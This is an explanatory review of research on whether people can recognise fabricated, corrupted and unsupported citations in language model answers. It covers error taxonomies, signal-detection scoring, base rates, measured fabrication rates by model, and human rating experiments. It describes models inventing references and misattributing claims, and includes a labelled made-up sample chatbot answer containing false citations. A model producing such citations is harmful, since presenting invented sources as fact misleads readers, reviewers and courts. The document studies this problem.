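# Can people recognise fabricated sources and citations in language model answers?

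## What a fabricated source is, and what it means to recognise one

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their answers often cite papers, court cases or web pages to support their claims. Some of those sources do not exist, and others exist but contain nothing like the claim. Both kinds of error have got past scientific reviewers and into court filings, so it is worth asking how well people notice them.

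The usual word for such errors is *hallucination*, but the field has no settled definition of it, as Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) point out in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*. Their own definition covers statements that a human expert judges "unverified", including any claim that comes without a source. That seems too wide for the present question. A physician in their case study cited nothing when answering patients' questions and, when pressed for a source, offered "med school", yet those answers had plenty of support. A narrower definition works better: a hallucination is model output that is false or unsupported but that the model presents as fact.

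Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether people notice when it makes things up. The answer might run like this (the answer is an invention, though three of the works behind it are real):

People often do not recognise fabricated sources in language model answers. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) showed that readers cannot spot false facts in text written by a language model. "Footnote Confidence in Conversational Search" (Marchetti and Oduya, 2024) reports that one user in nine opens a cited source. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) found that general warnings about chatbot mistakes have weak and mixed effects. A polite tone helps a little. Pak, Lindgren and Moore (2023), in *Human Factors*, found that "Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations".

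All four citations look equally credible. The one to Blanchard and colleagues is genuine, and their review does reach that conclusion about warnings. But a reader can confirm this only by finding the review and reading the passage, which takes about as much work as exposing a bad citation.

The article by Marchetti and Oduya does not exist. It is a *fabricated reference*, a citation to a work that nobody wrote. To catch it, a reader has to search for the title, then for the authors, and find nothing. Even then, the result is inconclusive, since databases have gaps and real references have typos. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of references in computing education papers, therefore called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches found no valid record and the entry also contained verifiably made-up details. It did not count an entry just because the author or venue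 was missing.

The citation to Pak is a *corrupted reference*, meaning that it mixes details of a real work with false ones. The real study is *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, published in Ergonomics in 2025. The chatbot's answer gets the co-authors, year and journal wrong. A search for the title finds the paper at once, and a hurried reader will probably stop there. To catch the errors, the reader has to compare each field of the citation with the record. Even a correct identifier can mislead. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), İlter describes a survey paper that cites a well-known study, Self-Refine, with the correct preprint number but invented authors and a lengthened title, so a reader who follows the number finds a real paper on the right subject.

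Studies differ on how much a real reference must be corrupted before it counts as fabricated. *CiteCheck* (2026), which presents an automatic citation checker, treats a corruption as minor if the underlying paper is still recognisable, and major if the result is a plausible reference to a paper that does not exist. Where a study draws the line affects how well people appear to do, because the same item may count as a missed fabrication in one study and a minor error in another.

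The remaining citation, to Loth, Kappes and Pahl, gives the correct details of a real paper. But they studied whether people can tell machine-written news from human-written news, not whether readers can spot false facts. They even checked the machine-written texts for factual consistency so that they would not be testing the detection of hallucinations. This is an *unsupported citation*, meaning that the work exists but does not contain the claim. A database search won't reveal the problem, so the reader has to open the paper and read as far as the methods.

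People misrepresented sources long before chatbots did, and the taxonomy in *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) covers both human and machine-assisted cases. Misrepresentation may well be the main problem with models that work from real documents. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave three chatbot tools up to 300 documents about TikTok litigation and policy, and found at least one hallucination in 30% of the outputs. In most of the errors, the tools added unsupported characterisations of the sources or turned somebody's opinion into a general statement, rather than inventing names or numbers.

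### Reading and looking up

A *rater* is anyone who judges a model's answer, such as a paid annotator, an ordinary user, a peer reviewer or a domain expert. A rater can judge a citation in two ways. *Recognition by reading* means deciding from the text alone whether the source is real. *Verification* means looking the source up and comparing it with the claim.

These activities are so different that calling both of them "detection" is a little misleading. Someone who knows the research on chatbot etiquette might read the sample answer and remember that Pak's co-authors were other people. Someone else might find "one user in nine" suspiciously neat. Most readers would notice nothing wrong. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of computational linguistics conferences, considers it nearly infeasible for a person to spot hallucinated citations by hand outside their own area of expertise,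 but found that simple title matching against reference databases was enough to detect them. In the sample answer, title matching would catch the Marchetti and Oduya reference but miss the corrupted Pak reference and the unsupported one to Loth and colleagues.

A study that forbids raters to look anything up measures a different ability from one that lets them search. When raters can search, their success depends partly on a source's *verifiability*, meaning how easily they can find it and compare it with the claim. A link to an open web page is easy to verify, but an unlinked reference to an out-of-print book is hard to verify even when it is genuine, and a rater who fails to find the book may wrongly conclude that it was invented.

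### Doubt, checking and reliance

People mostly use chatbots to get something done rather than to evaluate them, and looking things up takes time. Blanchard and colleagues split what happens in such situations into three parts. *Skepticism* is recognising that an answer may be inaccurate or may need checking. *Verification* is checking it against another source, and they separate attempted from successful verification because a person can check and still miss the error. *Reliance* is whether the answer affects the person's decision, which in practice means whether they act on it or adopt it, whatever they say about trusting it.

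Each can occur without the others:

- A student who pastes the sample answer into an essay without a second thought relies on it, with no doubt and no check.
- A teaching assistant who looks up every reference in every essay, as a matter of routine, verifies without any particular doubt and without using the answer for anything.
- A reader who finds the figure from Marchetti and Oduya too neat, and deletes the sentence without looking it up, is skeptical but neither verifies nor relies.

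Mixtures are also common. A student with a deadline may doubt the figure and leave it in anyway. Another may search for the title of the Pak paper, find it and mark it as checked. This second student tries to verify the citation but fails.

Blanchard and colleagues call doubt output-based when something in the answer prompts it, such as an inconsistency or an implausible number, and category-based when the person knows that a whole type of content, such as citations, tends to be wrong. A fluent fabricated reference contains very little to prompt output-based doubt, so a reader without specialist knowledge would need the category-based kind.

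Research has covered these parts unevenly. Of the 18 studies Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, all examine reliance, six examine verification and two examine skepticism. None examines all three. This limits what one can infer about why participants act on a false answer. They may not have suspected an error, may have suspected one but not bothered to check, or may have checked and misread what they found. A warning might help in the first case but would be useless in the last.

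Questionnaires also measure *perceived reliability*, which is how reliable a user judges a model's output to be. This can differ from how reliable the output is. Blanchard and colleagues cite a search experiment in which people reported a more satisfying experience with a language model than with ordinary search even when their decisions were less accurate. A rating therefore needs *criterion validity*, which is evidence that it agrees with an independent measure of the thing rated. For a rating of hallucination, that would mean agreement with a count of the errors in the output.

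### How to score a rater

In a recognition test, a rater judges whether each reference in a mixed set is genuine or fabricated. The *hit rate* is the share of fabricated references that the rater marks as fabricated. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of genuine references that the rater marks as fabricated. Neither rate means much alone, because a rater who marks every reference as fabricated has a perfect hit rate but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

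Psychologists combine the two rates using signal detection theory, which they first developed for tasks like hearing a faint tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account. Under this theory, every reference arouses some suspicion in the rater. Fabricated references arouse more on average, but the amount varies, so the distributions for real and fabricated references overlap. The rater sets a threshold, called the criterion, and marks any reference that arouses more suspicion than that as fabricated.

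*Sensitivity* is how far apart the two distributions lie, in units of their standard deviation:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.30) is about −0.52. A d' of 0 means that the rater cannot tell the two kinds apart. *Response bias* is where the threshold sits, and a common measure of it is

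c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

A negative c describes a suspicious rater, who says "fabricated" readily. A positive c describes a trusting one.

The aim is to separate people's ability to recognise fabricated references from their general tendency to be suspicious. If a warning raises the hit rate from 0.50 to 0.70, people may have got better at telling the difference, or they may have become more suspicious of all references, including genuine ones. We can tell which only by also looking at the false-alarm rate. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate isn't enough, nor is calculating the percentage of correct verdicts, because both measures still mix sensitivity with bias.

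d' is unaffected by response bias only if both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation, and there is no way to test that in a task with yes-or-no verdicts. The formula also fails when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This happens easily in small experiments, where a rater who sees five fabricated references may catch all five by luck. One repair is to add 0.5 to both the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind, before computing the rates.

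Researchers also differ in what they count as a hit. Pak and colleagues had students answer a hard quiz with the help of a simulated chatbot that gave false answers 30% of the time. A "hit" meant accepting a correct answer, and a "false alarm" meant accepting a hallucination, which would be a miss in a study of detecting fabricated references. Their data violated the assumption of normality, so they replaced d' with a measure called A', which runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Sensitivity was 0.80 with the polite chatbot and 0.79 with the neutral one, and users of the polite chatbot were more cautious about accepting its answers. An accuracy score alone would have combined sensitivity and caution into one number.

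### Spotting machine-written text is another task

Some research on whether people can recognise AI uses the same formula. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), for instance, the signal is an AI teammate and the noise is a human one. A d' from that experiment does not measure how well people recognise fabricated sources, though a hurried reader or a chatbot could easily cite it as if it did.

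People seem to be bad at this other task, telling whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Loth and colleagues collected 2,318 judgments of news fragments, using one slider for human or machine and another for legitimate or fake. They found no significant difference between the human-or-machine ratings of human-written and machine-written fragments, though about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so the comparison rests on few human texts. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports a similar result for research abstracts, where three of 33 guesses about model-written abstracts were right.

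Even people who could detect machine-written prose perfectly couldn't use that skill to find the fabricated sources in the sample answer above. A model wrote the whole answer, so they would flag all four citations, including the genuine one. Their hit rate and false-alarm rate would both be 1, giving a d' of zero for distinguishing fabricated sources from genuine ones. Human-written prose can also contain a fabricated source, as when an author writes a paper by hand and pastes in a single invented reference from a chatbot.

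### Why the base rate matters

Suppose a rater judges 100 references by reading them, and 20 are fabricated. With a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, the rater has a d' of about 1.05 and an accuracy of 70%. The rater catches 14 of the 20 fabricated references but also wrongly flags 24 of the 80 genuine ones. Only 14 of the 38 flagged references are fabricated, so a reference this rater flags is more likely to be genuine than fabricated.

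If only 2 of the 100 references are fabricated, the same rater flags an average of 1.4 fabricated references and 29.4 real ones, so fewer than 5% of the flagged references are fabricated. The rater's accuracy is still 70%, but a rater who accepts every reference without checking would score 98%.

The table adds some other imaginary raters. The first three have the same d' and differ only in bias.

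| Rater | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | Accuracy, 20 fabricated in 100 | Alarms that are right | Accuracy, 2 fabricated in 100 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed reader | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 70% | 37% | 70% | 5% |
| Suspicious reader | 0.90 | 0.59 | 1.05 | 51% | 28% | 42% | 3% |
| Trusting reader | 0.41 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 80% | 51% | 89% | 8% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% | no alarms | 98% | no alarms |
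| Looks everything up, with rare slips | 0.95 | 0.02 | 3.70 | 97% | 92% | 98% | 49% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well people recognise fabricated citations when fabrications are rare. If 2 in 100 citations are fabricated, a rater who looks up every citation is no more accurate than one who accepts them all without checking, and about half of the citations the first rater flags as fabricated are real.

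Whether such low base rates are realistic depends on where the references come from. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) mentions a test of 13 models in which between 14% and 95% of the generated citations were hallucinated. Fabrications are far rarer in published papers. One of the audits summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) found 4,046 among about 125.6 million references.

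In the first version of that preprint, İlter reported that 939 citations, or 17.0% of those in 50 survey papers on language models, led nowhere. On re-examination, none was a fabricated reference, and most of the alarms came from faults in the software that had read the papers. The corrected audit found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%. If the even-handed reader from the table checked those 9,012 references, they would raise about 9 correct alarms and 2,700 false ones. For even half of the alarms to be correct, the reader's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 30% to about 0.1%.

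So the claim that people can "reliably" recognise fabricated sources is incomplete without a hit rate, a false-alarm rate and a base rate. What readers do after flagging a reference also matters. Stanislaw and Todorov recount how radiologists once disagreed about the same X-rays, partly because their thresholds differed. The remedy was to screen all the images with a low threshold, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold. A similar two-stage check could work for references. With 2 fabrications in 100, the even-handed reader would have about 31 references to look up instead of 100, but would still miss three fabrications in ten.

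## What fabricated references look like and how often models produce them

How suspicious a fabricated reference looks depends on how the model wrote it. A model that cannot look anything up writes references as it writes everything else, by repeatedly adding a likely next piece of text. This method suits references well because they follow a rigid template of authors, title, journal, year and pages, and each research field has its own common surnames, venues and title phrases. In machine learning, for instance, the surname Vaswani and the conference NeurIPS appear often. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can combine such pieces into a reference in which every part is plausible but the whole matches no real publication.

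The details of a famous work appear so often in the training text that the most likely continuation is usually the true one. Those of obscure works appear much less often. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) describes an experiment by Linardon and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its citations on major depressive disorder, but 28 to 29% on less familiar mental disorders such as body dysmorphic disorder. Naser found a similar pattern when testing ten models. The share of references with no confident match to a real paper ranged from 26.6% in AI research to 50.1% in structural engineering, and all ten models did worse when the prompt asked for recent work instead of foundational work. None of them gave a formal reference in any of 3,030 answers to questions that didn't ask for one.

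When a model has web search, the software adds search results to the prompt, so the model can copy a real title and address instead of composing one. Tay, who heads data services at the library of Singapore Management University, attributes almost all the fabrications in recent audits of papers to general-purpose chatbots that don't look anything up. But a model with search still writes its citations piece by piece, and it may copy them incorrectly or cite something the search never returned. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that such systems mostly cite addresses from their search results. It found hallucinations both among those citations and among the ones that models produced without using the results.

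### Five kinds of fabricated reference

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted 100 fabricated references by type. Expert reviewers had missed all of them in papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. The table gives an example of each type and the clue that it is fabricated.

| Type | Share | Example | Clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66% | A journal article on avatars in virtual environments by "John Smith and Jane Doe" | A search finds no such title, and the journal volume does not contain the article. The generic names are a bonus. |
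| Partial corruption | 27% | An article on power system stability with nine authors who did publish together in 2020, but with the wrong title, volume and pages | The details disagree with the record of the real paper. |
| Hijacked identifier | 4% | "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", with a valid preprint number | The number opens a paper with another title and other authors. |
| Placeholder | 2% | A driving benchmark by "Firstname Lastname and Others" | The unfilled template is visible on the page. |
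| Invented plausible title | 1% | A 2023 piece on "induction heads in GPT-2", credited to a Nanda, probably the researcher Neel Nanda, who wrote similar articles that year | The author's real publications do not include the title. |

Placeholders are the only type that readers can reliably recognise by reading alone. They might also notice the names John Smith and Jane Doe, but most total fabrications are less obvious. Another in the set is a paper on a "spatio-temporal transformer" for event cameras, with four ordinary names and a real conference. Its wording isn't odd, so a reader would have to search the conference proceedings to discover that it isn't there. Ansari grades the types from trivial to very hard to detect, but these grades are one person's judgement and were not tested on readers.

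The shares also make the types look more distinct than they are. Ansari gave every reference a secondary type as well as a main one. An invented plausible title is the main type for only 1% of references in the table, but it was the secondary type for 63 of the 100, including most of the total fabrications. A hijacked identifier was the main type for 4 references and the secondary type for another 29.

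The percentages are best treated as rough. Ansari did all the coding alone, so we don't know whether a second person would have classified the references the same way. The data came from GPTZero, which sells AI detection and so has an interest in finding fabrications. Its software flagged references it could not trace, and its staff then confirmed that they were fabricated. The data exclude anything the software missed and anything authors or reviewers removed before publication. The fabrications in the data survived review but were caught by software, so they may differ from what models typically write.

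One fabricated computer vision reference in the set had already appeared in an early version of somebody else's preprint, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari suspects that a model picked it up from there. This seems to be unusual. When Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models passages that had contained a fabricated reference in print, the models generally invented a different one (*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*). Such cases still make verification harder, because a search for the title of a non-existent work will return something if other documents already cite it.

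### Why a working link misleads

Many references carry an identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication) or a number in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. A working identifier can reassure a reader even when other details in the reference are wrong, as in the garbled Self-Refine citation.

Topaz and colleagues found cases where the identifier belonged to a paper on another subject. One model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper, and another attached the identifier of an economics paper to a real title on immunotherapy. PubMed numbers run more or less consecutively, so an invented number of the right length will usually lead to a real paper, though not the one cited. The same is true of preprint numbers.

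Opening the link therefore reveals whether it is dead, but is a poor test for fabrication. Comparing the page with the citation takes only a few more seconds, but readers have to realise that a working link could be wrong.

A dead link can make a real source look invented. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that chatbots cited and looked up each dead one in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. For OpenAI's deep research tool, which searches in many steps and writes a long report, 10.1% of addresses were dead, but about two thirds of those had once led to a real page.

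### Clues in the text of a reference

Naser used a classifier, a program that learns to sort items from labelled examples, to try to measure how much a careful reader could learn from a reference alone. The examples were 69,557 references from the ten models. The classifier used 27 features of the text, including title length, number of authors, year and DOI format, and consulted no database.

The best version reached an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.876. This means that, given one hallucinated and one genuine reference chosen at random, the program has an 87.6% chance of giving the hallucinated one the higher score. Guessing would yield an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination would yield 1.

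Naser also trained the program on nine models at a time and tested it on the tenth. The average AUC fell to 0.834, ranging from 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.672 for Kimi K2.5. So some of the clues carry over between models, but a reader who had learned to spot one chatbot's invented references might do much worse with another's.

If suspicion follows two normal distributions with equal spread, AUC converts into the sensitivity measure d':

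AUC = Φ(d' / √2)

Here Φ is the inverse of z, so it turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. An AUC of 0.876 corresponds to a d' of about 1.6, and 0.834 to about 1.4. Both are better than the hypothetical even-handed reader's d' of 1.05, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.77. If fabrications were rare, even the program would raise mostly false alarms.

Each clue is weak on its own. Hallucinated references listed slightly fewer authors (1.81 on average, against 2.07), contained "et al." less often (5% against 22%) and had somewhat more recent dates. The date was the best single clue, with an AUC of 0.619, or a d' of roughly 0.43. By the same formula, a reader who relied on the date, with a threshold that favoured neither answer, would catch about 58% of the hallucinated references and wrongly flag about 42% of the genuine ones. The program did well because it combined many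 clues in complicated ways. A simpler version that added them up with fixed weights reached an AUC of only 0.726.

Naser's "hallucinated" label also covers many references that are probably real. Naser scored each reference by how closely its title, authors and year matched a database record, and called everything below 80 points out of 100 hallucinated. Of the references under that line, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79 and were probably real papers with imperfect details. In an automated web search of 75 such borderline cases, 71 were classed as genuine. Only 6.0% of the "hallucinated" references bore no resemblance to any indexed work. The classifier therefore learned mainly to tell clean references from slightly garbled ones, and its AUC for pure inventions could be higher or lower. The rate of total fabrication was much higher in Ansari's set, at 66%, probably in large part because GPTZero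 collected only references that it could not trace.

Even if all the labels were correct, the result would show only that the text contains usable information, not that people use it. The program had tens of thousands of labelled examples, whereas people rarely find out which of the references they read were false. Nobody could notice an average difference of a quarter of an author by looking at a single reference, either. But an expert has knowledge that the program lacked. Someone who has read all of Nanda's articles might well recognise that an article attributed to Nanda doesn't exist.

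Asking a model again reveals more about whether a citation is real than examining the text does. When a model produced the same citation in at least two of three runs, Naser could match it to a real work 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for citations that appeared only once. Agreement between models was an even stronger sign, as 95.6% of titles cited by three or more models were real, compared with 16.5% of those cited by only one. When a model invents a reference, it has no real work to reproduce, so the details tend to differ each time.

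### Rates for models without search

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews on 42 topics and tried to trace all 636 references. They found that 55% of the GPT-3.5 references and 18% of the GPT-4 references were fabricated. People still quote these figures, although the models are now several generations old.

Rates in later tests vary widely. In the 13-model test mentioned earlier, which found rates from 14% to 95%, Xu and colleagues collected 375,440 citations in 40 areas of computer science. They counted a citation as invalid if they found no nearly identical title in the databases or on the web, allowing for a difference of about one or two words in a long title. A real title with invented authors would therefore count as valid. In Naser's test, rates ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%, or from 9.3% to 23.8% if borderline matches count as real. For some models,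 borderline matches made up more than half of the apparent fabrications.

In the most informative recent test of models without search, Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, released between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply it. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated, meaning the title matched no paper in four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%.

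For each developer that supplied models in several sizes, the smallest model produced the fewest verifiable references. Ministral 3B fabricated references 98.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated. Declining is sensible when a model can't supply a source, but it makes a fabrication rate hard to interpret unless the refusal rate is reported with it.

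Responses that identified a real paper often got its details wrong. Topaz and colleagues called a response verifiable if its title matched a real paper and at least one identifier led to that paper. Among verifiable responses, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Typically, the first author was correct and the model had invented the others. One likely reason is that scholars often write "Smith et al.", so the first author's name appears with a paper far more often than the others' names do. Across all responses, 14.9% were correct in every field, while another 16.0% identified a real paper but got at least one detail wrong. So just over half of the references that would pass a check of the title and link contained an error.

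### Rates for models with search

Web search reduces fabrication, though early versions reduced it less than one might expect. *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (2025) reports that in April 2025, at least a third of the references from GPT-4o with web search were not real.

Rao and colleagues tested ten systems with web access, all from 2025 or earlier. Depending on the system, between 3.0% and 13.3% of the cited addresses were dead and had no archived copy, which suggests that most of these had never existed. The overall rate was 10.7% for deep research tools and 4.8% for models with ordinary search. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in deep research mode had the highest rate. It cited an average of 113 addresses per question, so a typical report probably contained about 15 dead ones.

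These percentages are not directly comparable with the rates for models without search, because Rao and colleagues counted web addresses, not bibliographic references, and an address that works may still lead to a page about something else. The archive is also incomplete, so some of the addresses that appear invented may have existed but never been saved.

The same researchers then gave three models a tool that tested links and let them revise their answers. The share of dead links fell below 1% for all three, and GPT-5.1's fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model that they tried first, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds of correction. A capable system that checks its own links can therefore remove most of the dead ones before anyone sees them, but this check would not remove a live link to the wrong paper.

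### Are fabricated references a thing of the past?

*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), a November 2026 study, retested 50 well-known claims about language models on 20 models, the newest from September 2026. One was Walters and Wilder's finding that 55% of citations were fabricated. With the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated any, although some models still did. Turner (2026), in a blog post about the study, also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the fabrication rate of current frontier models as at or near zero. The study is most likely the subject of the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past", which appeared on 28 November 2026 in *Weekend reads* (2026), a weekly round-up from Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retracted papers.

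Queen and Zou class the claim as "expired", which means that the fitted trend across models has dropped to a fifth of the original effect or less. If the effect is the share of citations that are fabricated, originally 55%, the claim could expire with 11% still fabricated, or about one in nine. Individual models can also be well above the trend. Fabrication has nearly vanished in the best recent models, which is a stronger result than "expired" requires.

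Topaz and colleagues found a higher rate, 35.3%, in models from the same year, but their newest model dates from May, and newer ones had come out by September. Their task was also harder. A model writing a literature review can choose what to cite and may stick to famous works, whereas Topaz and colleagues asked for a source for one particular passage. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference they had removed was itself fabricated, so there was no original to recall, though another real paper might have fitted. Search may also explain part of the gap, if the models in the rerun had access to it. Together, the two results suggest to me that the newest models seldom invent sources on an open request, but that a narrow request to a model without search remains risky.

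Audits of published papers don't contradict the headline, because they could not have detected a fall in fabrication among the models of September 2026. Authors wrote the audited papers months before publication, with the models they had then. Yin (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for *LLM hallucinations in the wild* and estimated that 146,932 of the references from 2025 alone were hallucinated. An audit of biomedical papers by Topaz and colleagues, summarised in *Hallucination Detector* (2026), found at least one fabricated reference in about one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026.

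The number of fabrications in print also depends on how many authors use chatbots and how many check the results. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers from the end of 2025 show signs of machine-assisted writing. When use is that widespread, even a low fabrication rate can produce many false references, particularly if some authors use older or smaller models. The headline may therefore become true of the best models well before it is true of the published literature.

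It also concerns only whether the cited works exist. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model that Topaz and colleagues tested, got every bibliographic field right in 54.6% of its responses. The researchers did not examine whether the real papers supported the passages that cited them. If invented references become rare while these errors persist, searching for titles will catch fewer of the bad citations, and readers will have to open the sources to find the rest.

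## Experiments in which people judge answers by reading alone

No published experiment appears to have tested whether librarians, students, researchers or anyone else can recognise fabricated references without looking anything up. None of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate has this design. Nobody therefore knows how often people reading alone would spot a fabricated reference, or how often they would mistake a real one for a fabrication.

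Rao and colleagues describe CiteAudit, a benchmark of 6,475 real and 2,967 fake citations. People validated the labels, and its creators then used it to test software. A researcher could use a few dozen of the same citations to test whether readers without access to a browser can tell which are fake.

Researchers have instead tested whether people notice false claims in model answers. This ability is related, but the results may not carry over to fabricated references. Readers can compare a false claim about health or geography with what they know of the world, but a fabricated reference conflicts only with the record of published works, which hardly anyone has memorised. Ordinary readers are therefore probably worse at noticing fabricated references than the experiments below suggest.

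### Rating answers for accuracy

Much of the evidence comes from experiments led by Mahjabin Nahar at Pennsylvania State University. In an early experiment, published in 2024, 419 participants rated answers that were either genuine or contained a minor or major hallucination. Some participants saw a warning about possible inaccuracies. On average, people rated genuine answers most accurate and those with major hallucinations least accurate.

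Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, used the same three kinds of answer with GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. They took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. For each question, they had a model write a correct answer, then a subtly wrong one and a more obviously wrong one. They checked the answers by hand and kept a question only if two models agreed that neither false answer implied the correct one.

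Each participant read nine answers, three of each kind, and rated each answer's accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate) and their own confidence in that judgement. Two of the three groups also had web search results, but the 191 people in the control group had only the text. The table shows the control group's averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Answer | Rated accuracy | Confidence in the rating |
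|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 (0.65) | 3.91 (0.72) |
| Minor hallucination | 3.66 (0.75) | 3.53 (0.79) |
| Major hallucination | 3.01 (0.93) | 3.74 (0.80) |

Ratings of genuine answers and minor hallucinations differed by only 0.32 points, or about 0.46 standard deviations. That is roughly the separation Naser's classifier achieved using only a reference's date. It probably overstates how well readers told the answers apart, because the standard deviations seem to describe each participant's average over three answers, and ratings of single answers vary more. Genuine answers and major hallucinations were much further apart, at 0.97 points or about 1.2 standard deviations.

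People were also reluctant to call anything false. On average, they rated minor hallucinations well on the "accurate" side of the scale and major hallucinations almost exactly in the middle. An average in the middle could mean that most readers were undecided, or that about half believed the answer and half didn't. Researchers therefore can't calculate a hit rate from a rating scale unless they decide which ratings count as "false".

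Participants were least confident about minor hallucinations. Perhaps some of them sensed a problem they couldn't identify, which in practice might be enough to make a person look something up. We can't tell from this experiment, because people in the control group had no opportunity to do so.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 599 participants on answers from two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike the 2025 study, this one did not divide hallucinations into minor and major. Participants rated genuine answers 0.82 points higher than hallucinations on a five-point scale. The gap in the 2025 control group was about 0.65 points, averaged across minor and major hallucinations, so the newer models' false answers were no harder to spot and may have been easier.

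This doesn't mean that people are getting better at noticing the errors newer models make. In both experiments, the models wrote false answers because the researchers told them to. Accidental errors may be subtler or fit better with the rest of the answer. The experiments also contained far more errors than a user would normally meet. Two thirds of the answers in the 2025 experiment were false, as were half of the definite answers in the 2026 one. Participants who noticed a few errors may have become suspicious of the rest.

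### A quiz with an unreliable chatbot

Pak and colleagues gave participants a reason to use a chatbot's answers, as people usually have outside experiments, by telling them to aim for the best possible grade on a quiz. Of the 196 students, who came from Clemson University and the US military academy at West Point, 76 worked alone and 120 had either a polite or a neutral chatbot. The chatbot answered 21 of the 30 multiple-choice questions correctly and nine incorrectly.

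One of the four options always matched the false answer. For example, when a student asked who designed Hearst Castle, the chatbot might correctly name Julia Morgan, or it might name Giancarlo Fabbroni, an invented Italian immigrant who supposedly drew up the plans in secret and died penniless.

Students were probably much worse at telling correct answers from hallucinations than the published sensitivity scores suggest. Those scores, about 0.8, would mean that students were fairly good at it. For the neutral chatbot, Pak and colleagues report a hit rate (correct answers accepted) of 0.64 and a false alarm rate (hallucinations accepted) of 0.25. These appear to be shares of all 30 questions, in which case the highest possible values are 0.70 and 0.30, not 1.

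The quiz scores support this reading. If students with the neutral chatbot had accepted only 64% of its 21 correct answers and 25% of its nine false ones, they would have scored only about 67%, even if they had answered correctly every time they rejected a false answer. They actually scored 68%, and such a perfect record is hardly credible when students without a chatbot scored only 39%. The next table therefore divides the published rates for correct and false answers by 0.70 and 0.30 respectively.

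| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 91% | 89% |
| Hallucinations accepted | 83% | 67% |
| Sensitivity (A'), as published | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity (A'), recalculated from the average rates | 0.64 | 0.73 |

If a hit instead means catching a false item, students with the neutral chatbot had a hit rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, which gives a d' of about 0.4. With the polite chatbot, the rates were 33% and 11%, for a d' of about 0.8. These d' values are estimates from group averages, but under either condition most students accepted most of the hallucinations, even though they saw after every question whether they had got it right.

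Politeness made a bigger difference in the recalculated figures than in the published sensitivity scores. Students with the polite chatbot found the quiz more mentally demanding, and Pak and colleagues think the chatbot's tone may have made them pay closer attention. But another chatbot had rewritten the answers to make them polite, which may have made the false ones sound strange. The polite version of the Fabbroni story ends with the remark that the architect's forgotten role "warrants polite further inquiry". A student might have found that sentence suspicious without reading more carefully than usual.

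One group accepted many more hallucinations than the other, but the two groups' ratings of their trust in the chatbot did not differ significantly, so the ratings revealed little about how often it misled these students.

### Do warnings help?

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. In the 2024 experiment by Nahar's group, a general warning of this kind led people to rate hallucinations as less accurate but did not significantly change their ratings of genuine answers. The warning seems to have helped people distinguish hallucinations from genuine answers, rather than making them more suspicious of all answers.

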